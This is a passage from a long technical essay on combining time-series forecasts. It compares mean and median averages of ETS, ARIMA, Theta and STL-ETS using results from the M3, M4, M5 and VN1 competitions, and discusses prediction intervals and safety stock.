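Using the mean instead of the median would have made little difference for most data. It would have raised the entry's overall sMAPE by 0.3% and left its MASE unchanged, so the entry would still have come sixth. On monthly series the mean was 0.3% better on both measures. On hourly data, however, its sMAPE was 16% higher. Complex exponential smoothing had more than twice the error of the combination there, and the median excluded most of its forecasts.

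The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two. If the four methods behaved alike, each would be among those two half of the time. On yearly data, complex exponential smoothing was among them only 27.5% of the time, and each of the other three more than 55%. The median therefore reduced the influence of complex exponential smoothing without estimating anything from past errors.

With three members, the median is the middle forecast, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In the take-away example, the median would often have been the ARIMA forecast, whose mean error was between those of the other two. The median's RMSE would probably have been closer to ARIMA's 46 than to the simple average's 41.

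Unlike the mean, the median can also have a larger absolute error than its members have on average. If the forecasts are 100, 100 and 130 and the actual value is 130, the members miss by 20 on average, and so does their mean, 110. The median, 100, misses by 30. For a pool of ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS, the mean seems the better default, and the median is worth considering for a larger pool that contains an unreliable method.

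### The typical series and the occasional failure

The best single method in M4 depended on the data's frequency and how the errors were summarised. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a collection of data sets with benchmark results, gives the mean and median sMAPE across series.

| | ETS | ARIMA | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, mean | 15.36 | 16.03 | 14.56 |
| Yearly, median | 8.97 | 10.20 | 9.23 |
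| Quarterly, mean | 10.29 | 10.52 | 10.31 |
| Quarterly, median | 5.61 | 5.80 | 6.06 |
| Monthly, mean | 13.53 | 13.08 | 13.01 |
| Monthly, median | 7.00 | 7.13 | 7.24 |

ETS had the lowest median error at all three frequencies, so it was the best of the three on a typical series. But its mean error was the highest on monthly data and well above Theta's on yearly data, so it must have made very large errors on a minority of series.

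Averaging helps with errors like these because each of the three methods contributes only a third of the forecast. Shaub similarly attributed his own entry's accuracy more to avoiding poor forecasts than to beating its best member. A forecaster who looks only at the typical series would underestimate this benefit.

### M5: Walmart's daily sales

The next competition, M5, was held in 2020 and used very different data. Entrants forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Adding totals by product, department, category, store and state to the 30,490 product-store series gives 42,840 series on twelve levels. Many of the product-store series are intermittent, meaning they contain a lot of zeros. Entrants also had data on prices, promotions and calendar events. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design and results.

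The score was the RMSE of each series scaled by the past errors of the naive forecast. The organisers averaged it within each level, with more weight on products that earned more revenue, and then gave the twelve levels equal weight. The single series for total sales therefore counted as much as all the product-store series together.

The benchmarks included automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and their simple average. In the version shown in the table, the organisers forecast each product in each store and added up the results.

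| Level | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Average of the two | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.426 | 0.829 | 0.522 | 0.199 |
| Store | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.644 | 0.400 |
| Product | 1.012 | 1.048 | 1.012 | 0.966 |
| Product in each state | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.929 |
| Product in each store | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.907 | 0.884 |
| All twelve levels | 0.671 | 0.908 | 0.723 | 0.520 |

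The average was 8% worse than exponential smoothing alone on the official score. It was also worse when the organisers forecast total sales and divided the result among the products, with scores of 0.720 for exponential smoothing, 0.745 for the average and 0.796 for ARIMA. The paper nevertheless lists the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA as better than either method. That is true of average ranks, on which the first version of the average came top of all 24 benchmarks. Average ranks weight every series equally, and 99.6% of the series are on the three most detailed levels, where the average tied with or beat exponential smoothing. Those levels carry only a quarter of the official score.

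At the product-store level, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and their average improved on the better one by about 1%, as expected if their errors had a correlation of around 0.96. For total sales, ARIMA's error was 1.95 times that of exponential smoothing. Even when errors are uncorrelated, averaging stops helping once that ratio reaches 1.73.

ARIMA probably did badly on the totals because it missed the weekly cycle. It scored 0.829, not far from the 0.921 of simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonal component. The weekly pattern is clear in the total but faint in the sales of one product in one shop, so automatic selection can easily leave it out there. A forecaster who averages methods before adding up their forecasts should also check the errors on the totals.

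The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark by 22.4%. The top 50 teams all beat it by more than 14%, but only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it at all. For total sales, the winner's error was less than half that of exponential smoothing, but for individual products in individual stores it was only 3.4% lower, and 2.5% lower than the simple average's. The statistical benchmarks in the table used only past sales, so the comparison wasn't like for like. When the organisers gave exponential smoothing two simple variables for promotions and events, the error of the version that starts from total sales fell by 6%.

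Each winning M5 forecast was an equal-weight average of six models built with LightGBM, software that fits a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The second and third entries averaged 5 and 43 models, also with equal weights. So M5 is evidence against using ETS and ARIMA as the members of an average for this kind of data, and against pairing a good method with a much worse one, but not against simple averaging.

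### VN1 and the naive forecast

Entrants in VN1, a smaller competition in autumn 2024, forecast 13 weeks of sales for more than 15,000 combinations of product and location from online sellers. Its organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, reported the results in Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners. The score was the total absolute error plus the size of the total bias, both as a percentage of sales.

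The winning team scored 46.4%, the naive forecast scored 50.7%, and a 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. Only eleven of more than 250 entrants finished ahead of a competitor who tried several models and then submitted the naive forecast. Vandeput attributes the naive forecast's strong result to the January start, because the moving average included the year-end peak while the naive forecast used only the latest week, when the peak was over. He doubts that the naive forecast would have done so well a few weeks later.

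Five of the top six entries combined different methods. The winners combined seasonal ARIMA, with a weight of 30%, with LightGBM and a method based on seasonal indices. Their program ran for 262 minutes, while most others finished within ten. None of the top 20 used exponential smoothing in its usual form.

In Vandeput's table, two teams combined LightGBM, Theta and a method called MFLES. One scored 49.6% and placed sixth, while the other scored 51.2% and finished behind the naive forecast. These results are a little less encouraging than his claim that combining is "as close as you can get to a free lunch". The entrants reported their own methods.

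### How far competition data represent real use

M4 is large, but its series differ from those that many companies forecast. Bojer and Meldgaard, in *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six contests on Kaggle, the data-science platform that later hosted M5. The series were daily or weekly and contained many zeros. All the data sets had higher entropy than M3 and M4, so they were harder to predict from their own past. Models trained on many series at once tended to win. In *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), two forecasters at Google praised M4 but pointed out ways it differed from forecasting in practice. M5 included a product hierarchy, prices and promotions partly in response to comments like these.

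M5 is a better guide than M4 for a shop forecasting daily sales of each product. The M4 results are more relevant to monthly sales of a product line, quarterly revenue or regional demand, because such series rarely contain zeros and usually have a visible trend or seasonal pattern.

Frequency also matters within M4. On daily series, single exponential smoothing, Theta, ETS and ARIMA all had sMAPEs between 3.01 and 3.13 in the Monash results, and Pawlikowski and Chorowska found no pool that clearly beat the naive forecast. Averaging has little to offer when no method can find a pattern. On hourly series, the daily and weekly cycles matter most. Theta's sMAPE was 43.0, against 28.1 for TBATS, which can model both cycles, and 11.7 for a single regression fitted to all the hourly series. An average of methods that can't model these cycles would not have closed that gap.

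There is less evidence on series length. No monthly series in M4 had fewer than 42 observations, so the results don't cover a product with only two years of monthly data. One monthly series had 2,794 observations, or more than 230 years, although the forecast covered only 18 months. Petropoulos and Svetunkov used the full history of nearly every series and suspect that fitting only the recent part would sometimes have been better, especially after a structural break.

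M4's series ended at many different times, so unusual conditions in any one period had less effect on the results. In M5 and VN1 every forecast covered the same few weeks, so their 42,840 and 15,000 series provide much less evidence than that many independent series would. The naive forecast did well in VN1, for example, but one seasonal turning point affected thousands of products at once, and a different start date could have changed the ranking.

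## Re-running the methods on competition data

Competition entries differ in so many ways that their ranking can't isolate the effect of averaging, but re-running the methods can. The test values from M3 and M4, which were hidden during the competitions, are now public, so a researcher can fit ETS and ARIMA to the original training data, score each method's forecasts, then average those same forecasts and score the average. The weakness is that the researcher can see the test data while deciding what to try, which the competitors could not.

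### ETS and ARIMA on the M3 series

Rob Hyndman fitted the automatic ETS and ARIMA functions from his R package, with default settings, to all 3,003 M3 series. He averaged the two forecasts for each period and scored the average alongside the original entrants' forecasts.

| Method | sMAPE | Ordinary percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 13.07 | 17.69 | 1.43 |
| ARIMA | 13.57 | 18.72 | 1.45 |
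| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 12.77 | 17.68 | 1.40 |
| Theta, M3 entry | 12.76 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro, M3 entry | 13.06 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX, M3 entry | 13.09 | 17.35 | 1.42 |

The average's sMAPE was 2.3% below that of ETS and 5.9% below that of ARIMA, but it only tied with ETS on ordinary percentage error. Picking one of the two methods at random would have given an expected sMAPE of 13.32, about 4% above the average's.

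The average also matched Theta, the competition's winner on sMAPE, when the same program scored both. Theta's published sMAPE of 13.01 would put the average 2% ahead, but Hyndman recalculated every entry's score from the submitted forecasts and usually got slightly lower values than those published. He could not find out why.

Hyndman described the average as better than any of the commercial software in the competition. It was better on sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX had a lower MAPE. The commercial entries also date from before 2000, and Hyndman and his colleagues had the M3 results available when they wrote their software.

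These scores give a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors of automatic ETS and ARIMA, which is otherwise hard to find. If we treat the scores as RMSEs, the formula for the error of a two-method average implies a correlation of about 0.84 from the sMAPE column and 0.89 from the MASE column. Both scores are based on absolute errors and combine thousands of different series, so the true correlation could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

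The developers of EViews, a commercial statistics package, repeated the test with their own automatic routines in *Automatic Forecasting of the M3 Data* (2015). They report the same recalculated scores for the M3 entries as Hyndman and very similar results for ETS, ARIMA and the average. Their routines did slightly better than his, which they attribute to a different optimiser and an ARIMA procedure that automatically chooses whether to take logs. Averaging again gave the lowest error, so the result doesn't depend on the details of one program.

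EViews also counted how often each method won. ETS beat ARIMA on a slight majority of the series, and the average beat each of them more often than not. Such counts overstate the benefit of averaging. The average's MAE can't exceed the mean of the two methods' MAEs, so the average beats ETS on every series where ARIMA does, and beats ARIMA on every series where ETS does. If ARIMA beats ETS on 48% of series, the average must beat ETS on at least 48% and ARIMA on at least 52%, even if averaging barely reduces the error. (sMAPE allows occasional exceptions.) The reduction in error is better evidence than the number of wins.

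### Adding a third method

In 2018 Srihari Jaganathan, whose own combination came fourth in M4, proposed the simple average of four standard methods (seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and Theta) as a benchmark. Hyndman responded by testing the four methods and the 11 simple averages of two or more of them on the M3 data, in a post reposted on R-bloggers. The table gives the MASE of each single method and of the best average.

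| Method | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.146 | 1.425 | 3.172 | 3.089 |
| ARIMA | 0.867 | 1.190 | 2.964 | 1.832 |
| ETS | 0.865 | 1.170 | 2.860 | 1.814 |
| Theta | 0.864 | 1.117 | 2.774 | 2.271 |
| Average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta | 0.828 | 1.064 | 2.690 | 1.805 |

The average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta beat the best single method by 4.2% on monthly series, 4.7% on quarterly, 3.0% on yearly and 0.5% on the others. It also had the lowest sMAPE of the five at every frequency.

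Hyndman's code picks the subset with the lowest MASE anywhere in the results, and that value came from the monthly series. ETS-ARIMA-Theta was therefore the best of all 15 subsets on monthly series. At the other frequencies it beat the four single methods, but another average, such as ETS with Theta, might have beaten it.

Hyndman also chose the best subset on the test data he used to measure its error, so its score is probably a little too good. The size of this effect depends on how noisy the scores are. In a comparison of ETS and ARIMA variants on freerangestats.info, the standard deviation of a method's MASE on a single series was estimated at 0.40, after allowing for how hard the series is. Averaged over 1,428 monthly series, that gives a standard error of about 0.011. If all 15 subsets were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best would look better than it really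 is by about 1.7 standard errors, or 0.018, which is half of the average's lead over Theta. The real effect must be smaller, because the subsets share members and their errors are therefore strongly correlated. ETS, ARIMA and Theta also did well together on new data in M4, which supports the choice.

Hyndman's two tests show that adding Theta made the average more accurate. Weighting the four columns by their numbers of series gives the three-method average an overall MASE of 1.34. The same calculation gives 1.43 for ETS and 1.45 for ARIMA, as in the first test, so the two tests are comparable. Adding Theta therefore lowered the average's MASE from 1.40 to 1.34, about 4%, and its sMAPE from 12.77 to 12.40, about 3%. Theta alone was only about as accurate as ETS, so its forecasts must have differed from the others in ways that improved the average. This may be because Theta projects half the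 fitted slope, while ETS and ARIMA choose their trends in other ways.

Another candidate for the third method in the average is X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the program that national statistics offices use for seasonal adjustment. It selects its own seasonal ARIMA model and, unlike R's automatic ARIMA function, checks for outliers, sudden shifts in level and Easter effects. *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (freerangestats.info, 2015) tested it on the M3 data. Without manual help, it failed to fit a model to 412 of the 3,003 series, sometimes because it chose the wrong amount of differencing. On the rest, it was slightly less accurate than automatic ARIMA on MASE and slightly more accurate on percentage errors.

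The blogger filled the 412 gaps with forecasts from automatic ARIMA. Averaging the two programs' forecasts then beat each program on every measure, although both use ARIMA models. Adding ETS improved the average further, and according to a later post on freerangestats.info, the three-method average had a lower MASE than Theta. On the 14% of series with filled gaps, two-thirds of that average was the ARIMA forecast, so the gain came from the other series. A method that fails on one series in seven is still a poor choice for a company that wants to forecast without supervision.

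### What STL-ETS might add

Most of the evidence on STL-ETS is about its accuracy as a single model. In the transformation test by freerangestats.info, it was about as accurate as ARIMA and slightly less accurate than ETS when none of them used a transformation. A regression on all the results found no reliable difference between ETS and STL-ETS, with an estimated reduction in MASE of 0.006 from adjusting with STL first and a standard error of 0.009.

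The results differed much more on individual series, many of which had a far larger error under one approach than under the other, though neither approach was consistently worse. Methods that are equally accurate overall but differ on individual series are good candidates for averaging. Averaging them may still not help, because their errors can differ greatly in size and have the same sign.

STL-ETS had a MASE less than 1% above the mean of ETS and ARIMA. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding a third method of that accuracy to the average lowers the error as long as its errors have an average correlation with theirs below about 0.93. STL-ETS takes its trend from an ETS model, so its correlation with ETS could well be higher than that, but its correlation with ARIMA is probably lower. The margin is narrow either way, so I expect a small gain or none.

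The accuracy of an STL-based member also depends on the model used for the seasonally adjusted series. *FFORMPP* reports M4 results for a method that removes seasonality with STL and then forecasts with an autoregression. Its MASE was 2.02 on quarterly series and 1.33 on monthly series, compared with 1.16 and 0.95 for ETS. The autoregression may have pulled forecasts for trending series back towards their past average.

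Computing time is hardly an obstacle. In the same paper, STL with an autoregression took about a second for 100 monthly series on a server, ETS took almost two minutes, and automatic ARIMA took more than seven. STL-ETS would take longer than STL with an autoregression, but it has to search only the non-seasonal ETS forms.

Old STL-ETS results may also differ from those the current software gives. According to the release notes in CRAN's *forecast 8.24.0*, the default seasonal window in the STL forecasting functions changed in version 8.15 after extensive empirical testing. The 2017 blog test used the earlier default, so STL-ETS may do somewhat better today.

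Theodosiou (2011), in *Forecasting monthly and quarterly time series using STL decomposition*, came closer to testing STL against averaging. Her method splits a series with STL, forecasts linear combinations of the parts, and recombines the forecasts. On series from the first M competition and from NN3, a later contest, it did well against ARIMA, Theta, Holt-Winters and damped-trend smoothing, particularly at long horizons. She then compared it with a simple average of those four methods. That average didn't include the STL method, so the comparison doesn't show whether a forecaster should add one.

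None of these studies averaged ETS and ARIMA with and without STL-ETS on the same series, so the effect of adding STL-ETS to the other two is unmeasured. The eating-out example is only an illustration from one series. The experiment would be easy to run because Hyndman's subset program lets users add a method by giving it a letter. A fifth method would raise the number of subsets from 15 to 31. The test would have to leave out the yearly series.

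### Averaging a method with variants of itself

STL can also be used in bagging, which averages ETS forecasts from many artificial versions of one series. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2014) tested this on M3 in *Bagging Exponential Smoothing Methods using STL Decomposition and Box-Cox Transformation*, with 30 versions of each series. On monthly data, their best variant had an sMAPE of 13.74, against 14.38 for plain ETS. They concluded that it significantly outperformed every original M3 method on those series, but their own test found no significant difference from Theta or ForecastPro. On quarterly data, the same variant had a higher sMAPE than plain ETS, 10.06 against 9.84, and none of the differences between the exponential smoothing methods were significant.

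Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, asked why bagging works. The artificial series used in bagging can lead the software to choose a different model form, estimate different parameters for the same form, or forecast from slightly different data. They isolated each effect on the 4,004 series of the M and M3 competitions, using 99 artificial versions of each series plus the original. The table gives the overall sMAPE, in which monthly series carry about 72% of the weight because every forecast counts equally and monthly series have the longest horizon.

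| What the forecaster averages | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only one selected model | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| All ETS forms, weighted by an information criterion | 13.60 | – |
| Full bagging | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| The different model forms, fitted to the original series | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| One form with different parameter values | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| One form with fixed parameters, run on the artificial series | 13.95 | 14.48 |

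Nearly all of the gain from bagging came from using several model forms. Averaging over forms, with each weighted by how often the software picked it, was at least as accurate as full bagging. Averaging over parameter values helped less, and for ARIMA it made the forecasts less accurate, raising the MASE from 1.246 to 1.318.

Full bagging lowered sMAPE by 4.6% for ARIMA and 1.4% for ETS, which fits the evidence that ARIMA selection is unstable. For monthly series, the gain from averaging ARIMA forms shrank by about 0.07 percentage points for each extra month of history. Five more years of data would therefore remove about four points of the gain, presumably because the software selects more reliably from a long series. The gain from full bagging showed no such pattern.

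If the gain comes from combining different model forms, averaging methods from different families should do even better. Two of the tests above can be compared because both cover the M3 series and give nearly the same sMAPE for plain ETS.

| Method | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS alone | 14.14 | 9.60 | 17.11 |
| Bagged ETS, 100 fits per series | 13.63 | 9.75 | 17.03 |
| Average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta | 13.54 | 9.01 | 16.04 |

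Three fits from different families beat 100 fits from one family at all three frequencies, by 8% on quarterly series and 6% on yearly ones. The monthly gap is under 1%, so Hyndman's choice of subset could explain it.

### Which members to include

Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, measured the effect of averaging models indiscriminately. They fitted all 30 ETS forms to 2,426 series from monthly M3 data, US inventory statistics, weekly sales of a UK manufacturer and daily sales of a US supermarket chain. For each series they forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 successive origins. The table gives the MAE relative to the single form with the best AICc, so a value below 1 means the combination had a lower error than the selected form.

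| Combination | M3 monthly | Inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 forms, equal weights | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 |
| Equal-weight subset with the lowest past error | 0.991 | 1.033 | 1.041 | 1.037 |
| All 30 forms, weights from AICc | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| All 30 forms, weights from past errors | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 |
| Best quarter of forms, weights from past errors | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 |

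The equal-weight average of all 30 forecasts did worse than selection on all four data sets, because it includes 20 seasonal forecasts for a series without seasonality and 10 non-seasonal forecasts for a strongly seasonal one. AICc weights avoid this problem because they are close to zero for forms that fit badly.

Dropping the weaker forms before combining helped on inventories and supermarket sales, where it turned a 2% loss into a gain of just under 1%. On the M3 series, however, weighting all 30 forms by their past errors worked better than keeping only the best quarter. Across all the series, the error of the best pools was about 1.7% lower than that of selection and less than 1% lower than that of the full weighted combination. These results support Kourentzes and colleagues' preference for pooling over both alternatives, but the margins are small.

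They also propose a rule for deciding how many forecasts to keep. The forecaster ranks the forecasts from best to worst on AICc or past error and stops at the first unusually large jump in the score. A jump is unusual if it exceeds the third quartile of the jumps so far by more than 1.5 times their interquartile range, which is the usual rule for outliers in a box plot. This did about as well as keeping the best quarter or half, and it doesn't require choosing a fraction.

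Automatic ETS and ARIMA already screen out most unsuitable forms when they choose a model, so neither is likely to forecast a seasonal pattern for a series that has none. Equal weights are therefore much safer for ETS, ARIMA and Theta than for 30 unselected forms.

On the M4 data, one unsuitable model can make a combined forecast much less accurate. *FFORMPP* lists 12 models, seven of which apply to yearly series and ten to quarterly and monthly series. One is a white-noise model, which ignores the trend and the latest level of the series. The table gives the MASE of several single models and of three ways to combine the listed models.

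| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 3.44 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| ARIMA | 3.40 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Theta | 3.37 | 1.24 | 0.97 |
| Random walk with drift | 3.07 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| White noise | 13.42 | 6.50 | 4.11 |
| Mean of all models | 4.09 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Median of all models | 3.29 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Median of the four models with the lowest predicted error | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

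The mean of all models was 19% worse than ETS on yearly series and 36% worse on quarterly ones. Its error was still lower than its members' average error, as it must be, but this is not evidence of a good forecast because the members include a white noise model.

The white-noise forecasts had little effect on the median, which did about as well as the good single models. Choosing the methods separately for each series gave the best results. *FFORMPP* does this with a statistical model that predicts each method's error from features such as the strength of the trend and seasonality, then takes the median forecast of the methods with the lowest predicted errors. Over all the M4 series, the MASE was lowest, at 1.57, with four, six or eight methods, compared with 1.75 with one, 1.67 with two and 1.66 with ten.

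ARIMA and ETS were in most of the chosen pools of four. ARIMA appeared for 83% of yearly, 93% of quarterly and 89% of monthly series, and ETS for 80%, 83% and 74%. The STL-based method appeared for only 13% of quarterly and 20% of monthly series, as expected from its poor results when used alone.

Lichtendahl and Winkler screened methods for accuracy and also dropped those with highly correlated errors. Theta was about as accurate as ETS, but including it lowered the error of the average by 4%, which suggests that low correlation is worth looking for once a method is accurate enough.

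Studies comparing the mean and the median disagree. Kourentzes and colleagues cite some that favour the median, one by Stock and Watson that supports the mean, and one that found no significant difference. In their own earlier work on neural networks, the mean needed a large number of forecasts before its accuracy settled down, far more than the median did. The M4 table suggests why the studies disagree. The median is much better when the pool contains a very poor member, but a forecaster who knows which member is poor can remove it.

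### When the average lost to its best member

Averaging two similar methods can also give less accurate forecasts than the better method alone if the other method is sufficiently worse. An earlier version of Hyndman's ETS and ARIMA results appears in R-bloggers' *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*. ARIMA did worse in that version, probably because the software has since improved. Together, the two versions give six comparisons on the same 3,003 series.

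| Measure and version | ARIMA's error relative to that of ETS | Average's error relative to that of ETS |
|---|---|---|
| MASE, later | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MASE, earlier | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| sMAPE, later | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| sMAPE, earlier | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary percentage error, later | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary percentage error, earlier | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The average beat ETS by about 2% when ARIMA was up to 5% worse than ETS, tied when ARIMA was 6% worse, and lost when ARIMA was 10% worse. This is close to the calculated result for errors with a correlation of about 0.9. However, the result depends on the error measure as well as the gap between the methods. Ordinary percentage errors become very large when the actual value is near zero, so a few series where ARIMA forecast far too high could explain the last two rows.

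When three methods are averaged, two can make up for a third that is far behind. On M3's "other" series, Theta's MASE was 25% higher than that of ETS, yet the average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta still beat ETS by 0.5%. ETS and ARIMA were almost equally accurate on these series and together had two-thirds of the weight.

On M4's yearly series, a random walk with drift beat the average. This method starts from the last observation and adds the average past change for each year ahead. Its MASE was 3.07, which was 9% to 11% better than Theta, ARIMA and ETS and 7% better than the median of all the models. But it was 15% worse than ETS on quarterly series and 24% worse on monthly series. A forecaster who used it on every series because it did well on yearly data would have done much worse than the median.

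## Prediction intervals and stock levels

The tests so far have mostly scored point forecasts, but a shop deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how far sales could exceed the forecast. With each forecast, software for ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS returns a prediction interval, a range meant to contain, for example, 95% of outcomes. Averaging the point forecasts does not produce an interval for the combined forecast.

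Using one model's prediction interval for the average forecast gives the wrong centre and usually the wrong width. Suppose ETS forecasts 100 and ARIMA forecasts 110, each with normal errors and an estimated standard deviation of 10, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average forecast is 105. The table compares the two models' own 95% intervals with four ways of calculating one for the average.

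| 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS alone | 80.4 | 119.6 | 39.2 |
| ARIMA alone | 90.4 | 129.6 | 39.2 |
| Error variance of the average | 86.4 | 123.6 | 37.2 |
| Average of the two lower ends and the two upper ends | 85.4 | 124.6 | 39.2 |
| Equal mixture of the two distributions | 83.1 | 126.9 | 43.8 |
| Envelope, from the lowest end to the highest | 80.4 | 129.6 | 49.2 |

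### Narrower or wider than the members

The formula for the error variance of a two-method average gives 90 here. In *fable*, a forum thread about the R package, a developer told Amarjit that the software estimates the correlation between the models and applies this kind of formula. At the time, it did so only when the models' forecast distributions were normal, and otherwise returned only point forecasts. A model fitted to logs has a skewed forecast distribution in the original units, so an average that included ARIMA and STL-ETS models fitted to logs would have had no prediction interval.

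An equal mixture treats each member's distribution as equally likely to be the right one. To draw an outcome from it, pick a member at random and then draw from that member's distribution. The mean of the mixture is the simple average, and its variance is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2,$$

the mean of the members' variances plus the spread of their forecasts. In the example this is $100+25=125$. The more the members disagree, the wider the interval.

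The mixture's variance is the members' mean variance plus the spread, while the ambiguity decomposition gives the squared error of the average as the members' mean squared error minus the spread. Both formulas are correct. If each member's stated variance equals its true expected squared error, the mixture's variance is therefore too large by twice the spread on average. With a member error variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.8, the spread averages 10, so the average has an error variance of 90 and the mixture has a variance of 110. In this example, the mixture is about right only if the members understate their own variance by 20%, in which case their 95% intervals cover about 92% of outcomes.

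ETS and ARIMA prediction intervals usually cover fewer outcomes than they are meant to. The software calculates them as if the selected model were the true one, so they leave out the risk that its form is wrong. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports that, across several categories of M3 series, 90% intervals covered 79% to 88% of outcomes for ETS and 73% to 90% for ARIMA.

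### Testing the envelope on M3

In *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, Ellis (2016) proposed the envelope as a deliberately cautious interval for the average of ETS and ARIMA. Ellis fitted both methods to all 3,003 M3 series and counted how many of the hidden values fell inside each interval. In a second run, Ellis simulated the intervals by resampling past errors instead of calculating them from formulas.

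| Nominal coverage | ETS | ARIMA | Envelope of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, from formulas | 75% | 74% | 83% |
| 95%, from formulas | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| 80%, simulated | 72% | 70% | 80% |
| 95%, simulated | 88% | 86% | 92% |

The envelope came close to its nominal coverage, while the individual models' intervals fell short by 5 to 10 percentage points. Resampling made the intervals slightly worse, as *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* also found.

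There is no theoretical reason for the envelope to cover 95%. It comes close because its extra width roughly makes up for the uncertainty that the members' intervals leave out. That extra width depends on how much the members disagree. When the software picks equivalent ETS and ARIMA models, their intervals nearly coincide and the envelope is about as narrow as either. The 94% must therefore be an average over series with too little coverage and series with too much.

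Monthly series also dominate the result, because every forecast counted equally and they supply 69% of the forecasts. Ellis later repeated the test on M3, the first M competition and a tourism data set, separating the frequencies:

- For quarterly and monthly series, the 95% envelope had good coverage, better than that of ETS or ARIMA alone.
- The 80% envelope covered too much on the quarterly and monthly series of M3 and the tourism data, but not on those of the first M competition.
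- For yearly series, the envelope was still too narrow at both levels in all three collections.

Ellis concluded that the method is better than the alternatives for 95% intervals at any frequency, but that its 80% intervals are too wide on monthly data. The yearly result matters most for anyone planning years ahead, because even the widest interval in the table would be too narrow for them.

Adding a member to the average can never narrow the envelope of the members' prediction intervals, so one bad method is enough to make it too wide. The R package forecastHybrid, which Ellis wrote with David Shaub, uses this envelope and by 2016 averaged six models by default. *forecastHybrid 0.3.0 on CRAN* (2016) reports that Hyndman tried the package on monthly carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa and found the intervals far too wide. Ellis agreed, and often uses only ETS and ARIMA.

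For a larger pool, the forecaster can combine the ends of the intervals instead. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the medians of their four methods' lower and upper ends, and came sixth in M4 for both intervals and point forecasts. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) averages the ends, with equal or estimated weights. These intervals don't widen as methods are added, but they don't correct overconfidence that all the methods share. If two methods' 95% intervals each cover 88% of outcomes and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the ends gives about 89% coverage.

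Intervals can also come from the average's own past errors, which already reflect the correlation between the members and any mistakes in selecting them. Tassone and Rohani (2017), in *Our quest for robust time series forecasting at scale*, describe how a forecasting team at Google did this. The program forecasts one week ahead, adds an error drawn from the past one-week errors, treats the result as data, and repeats this 52 times to simulate a year. After 1,000 or 10,000 simulated years, the range of values for each week gives the interval. This takes a lot of computing and enough past forecasts to estimate the size of large errors. Tassone and Rohani recommend checking the coverage but report no coverage figures.

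### From error to safety stock

Safety stock is the extra stock a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. The textbook formula is

$$\text{safety stock}=k\,\sigma_L,$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error over the lead time, the wait between ordering and delivery. The factor $k$ is 1.64 if the company wants enough stock 95% of the time. Only the upper side of the forecast distribution matters here. In the M3 categories above, actual values exceeded the 95th percentile of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts between 5% and 14% of the time, so a company stocking to that level would in some categories run out nearly three times as often as planned.

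Companies often estimate $\sigma_L$ by multiplying the one-period error by $\sqrt L$. With a weekly error of 20 and a four-week lead time, this gives 40. The rule assumes that errors in different weeks are unrelated. If a wrong trend makes all four errors the same, the true figure is 80.

In *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, Barrow and Kourentzes (2016) tested averaging on 173 weeks of sales for each of 229 products from a UK maker of household and personal care goods. They fitted six methods to the first 104 weeks: the naive forecast, ETS, a pure autoregression, ARIMA, Theta and MAPA. MAPA fits exponential smoothing to the series at several time scales, such as weekly and monthly totals, and combines the results. They then forecast one, three and five weeks ahead from successive origins in the remaining 69 weeks, and compared the six methods with 13 ways of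 combining them. The table shows RMSE scaled by each product's average sales.

| Method | 1 week ahead | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.711 |
| ARIMA | 1.446 | 0.701 | 0.721 |
| Theta | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| MAPA | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Mean of six | 0.697 | 0.675 | 0.696 |
| Median of six | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.689 |

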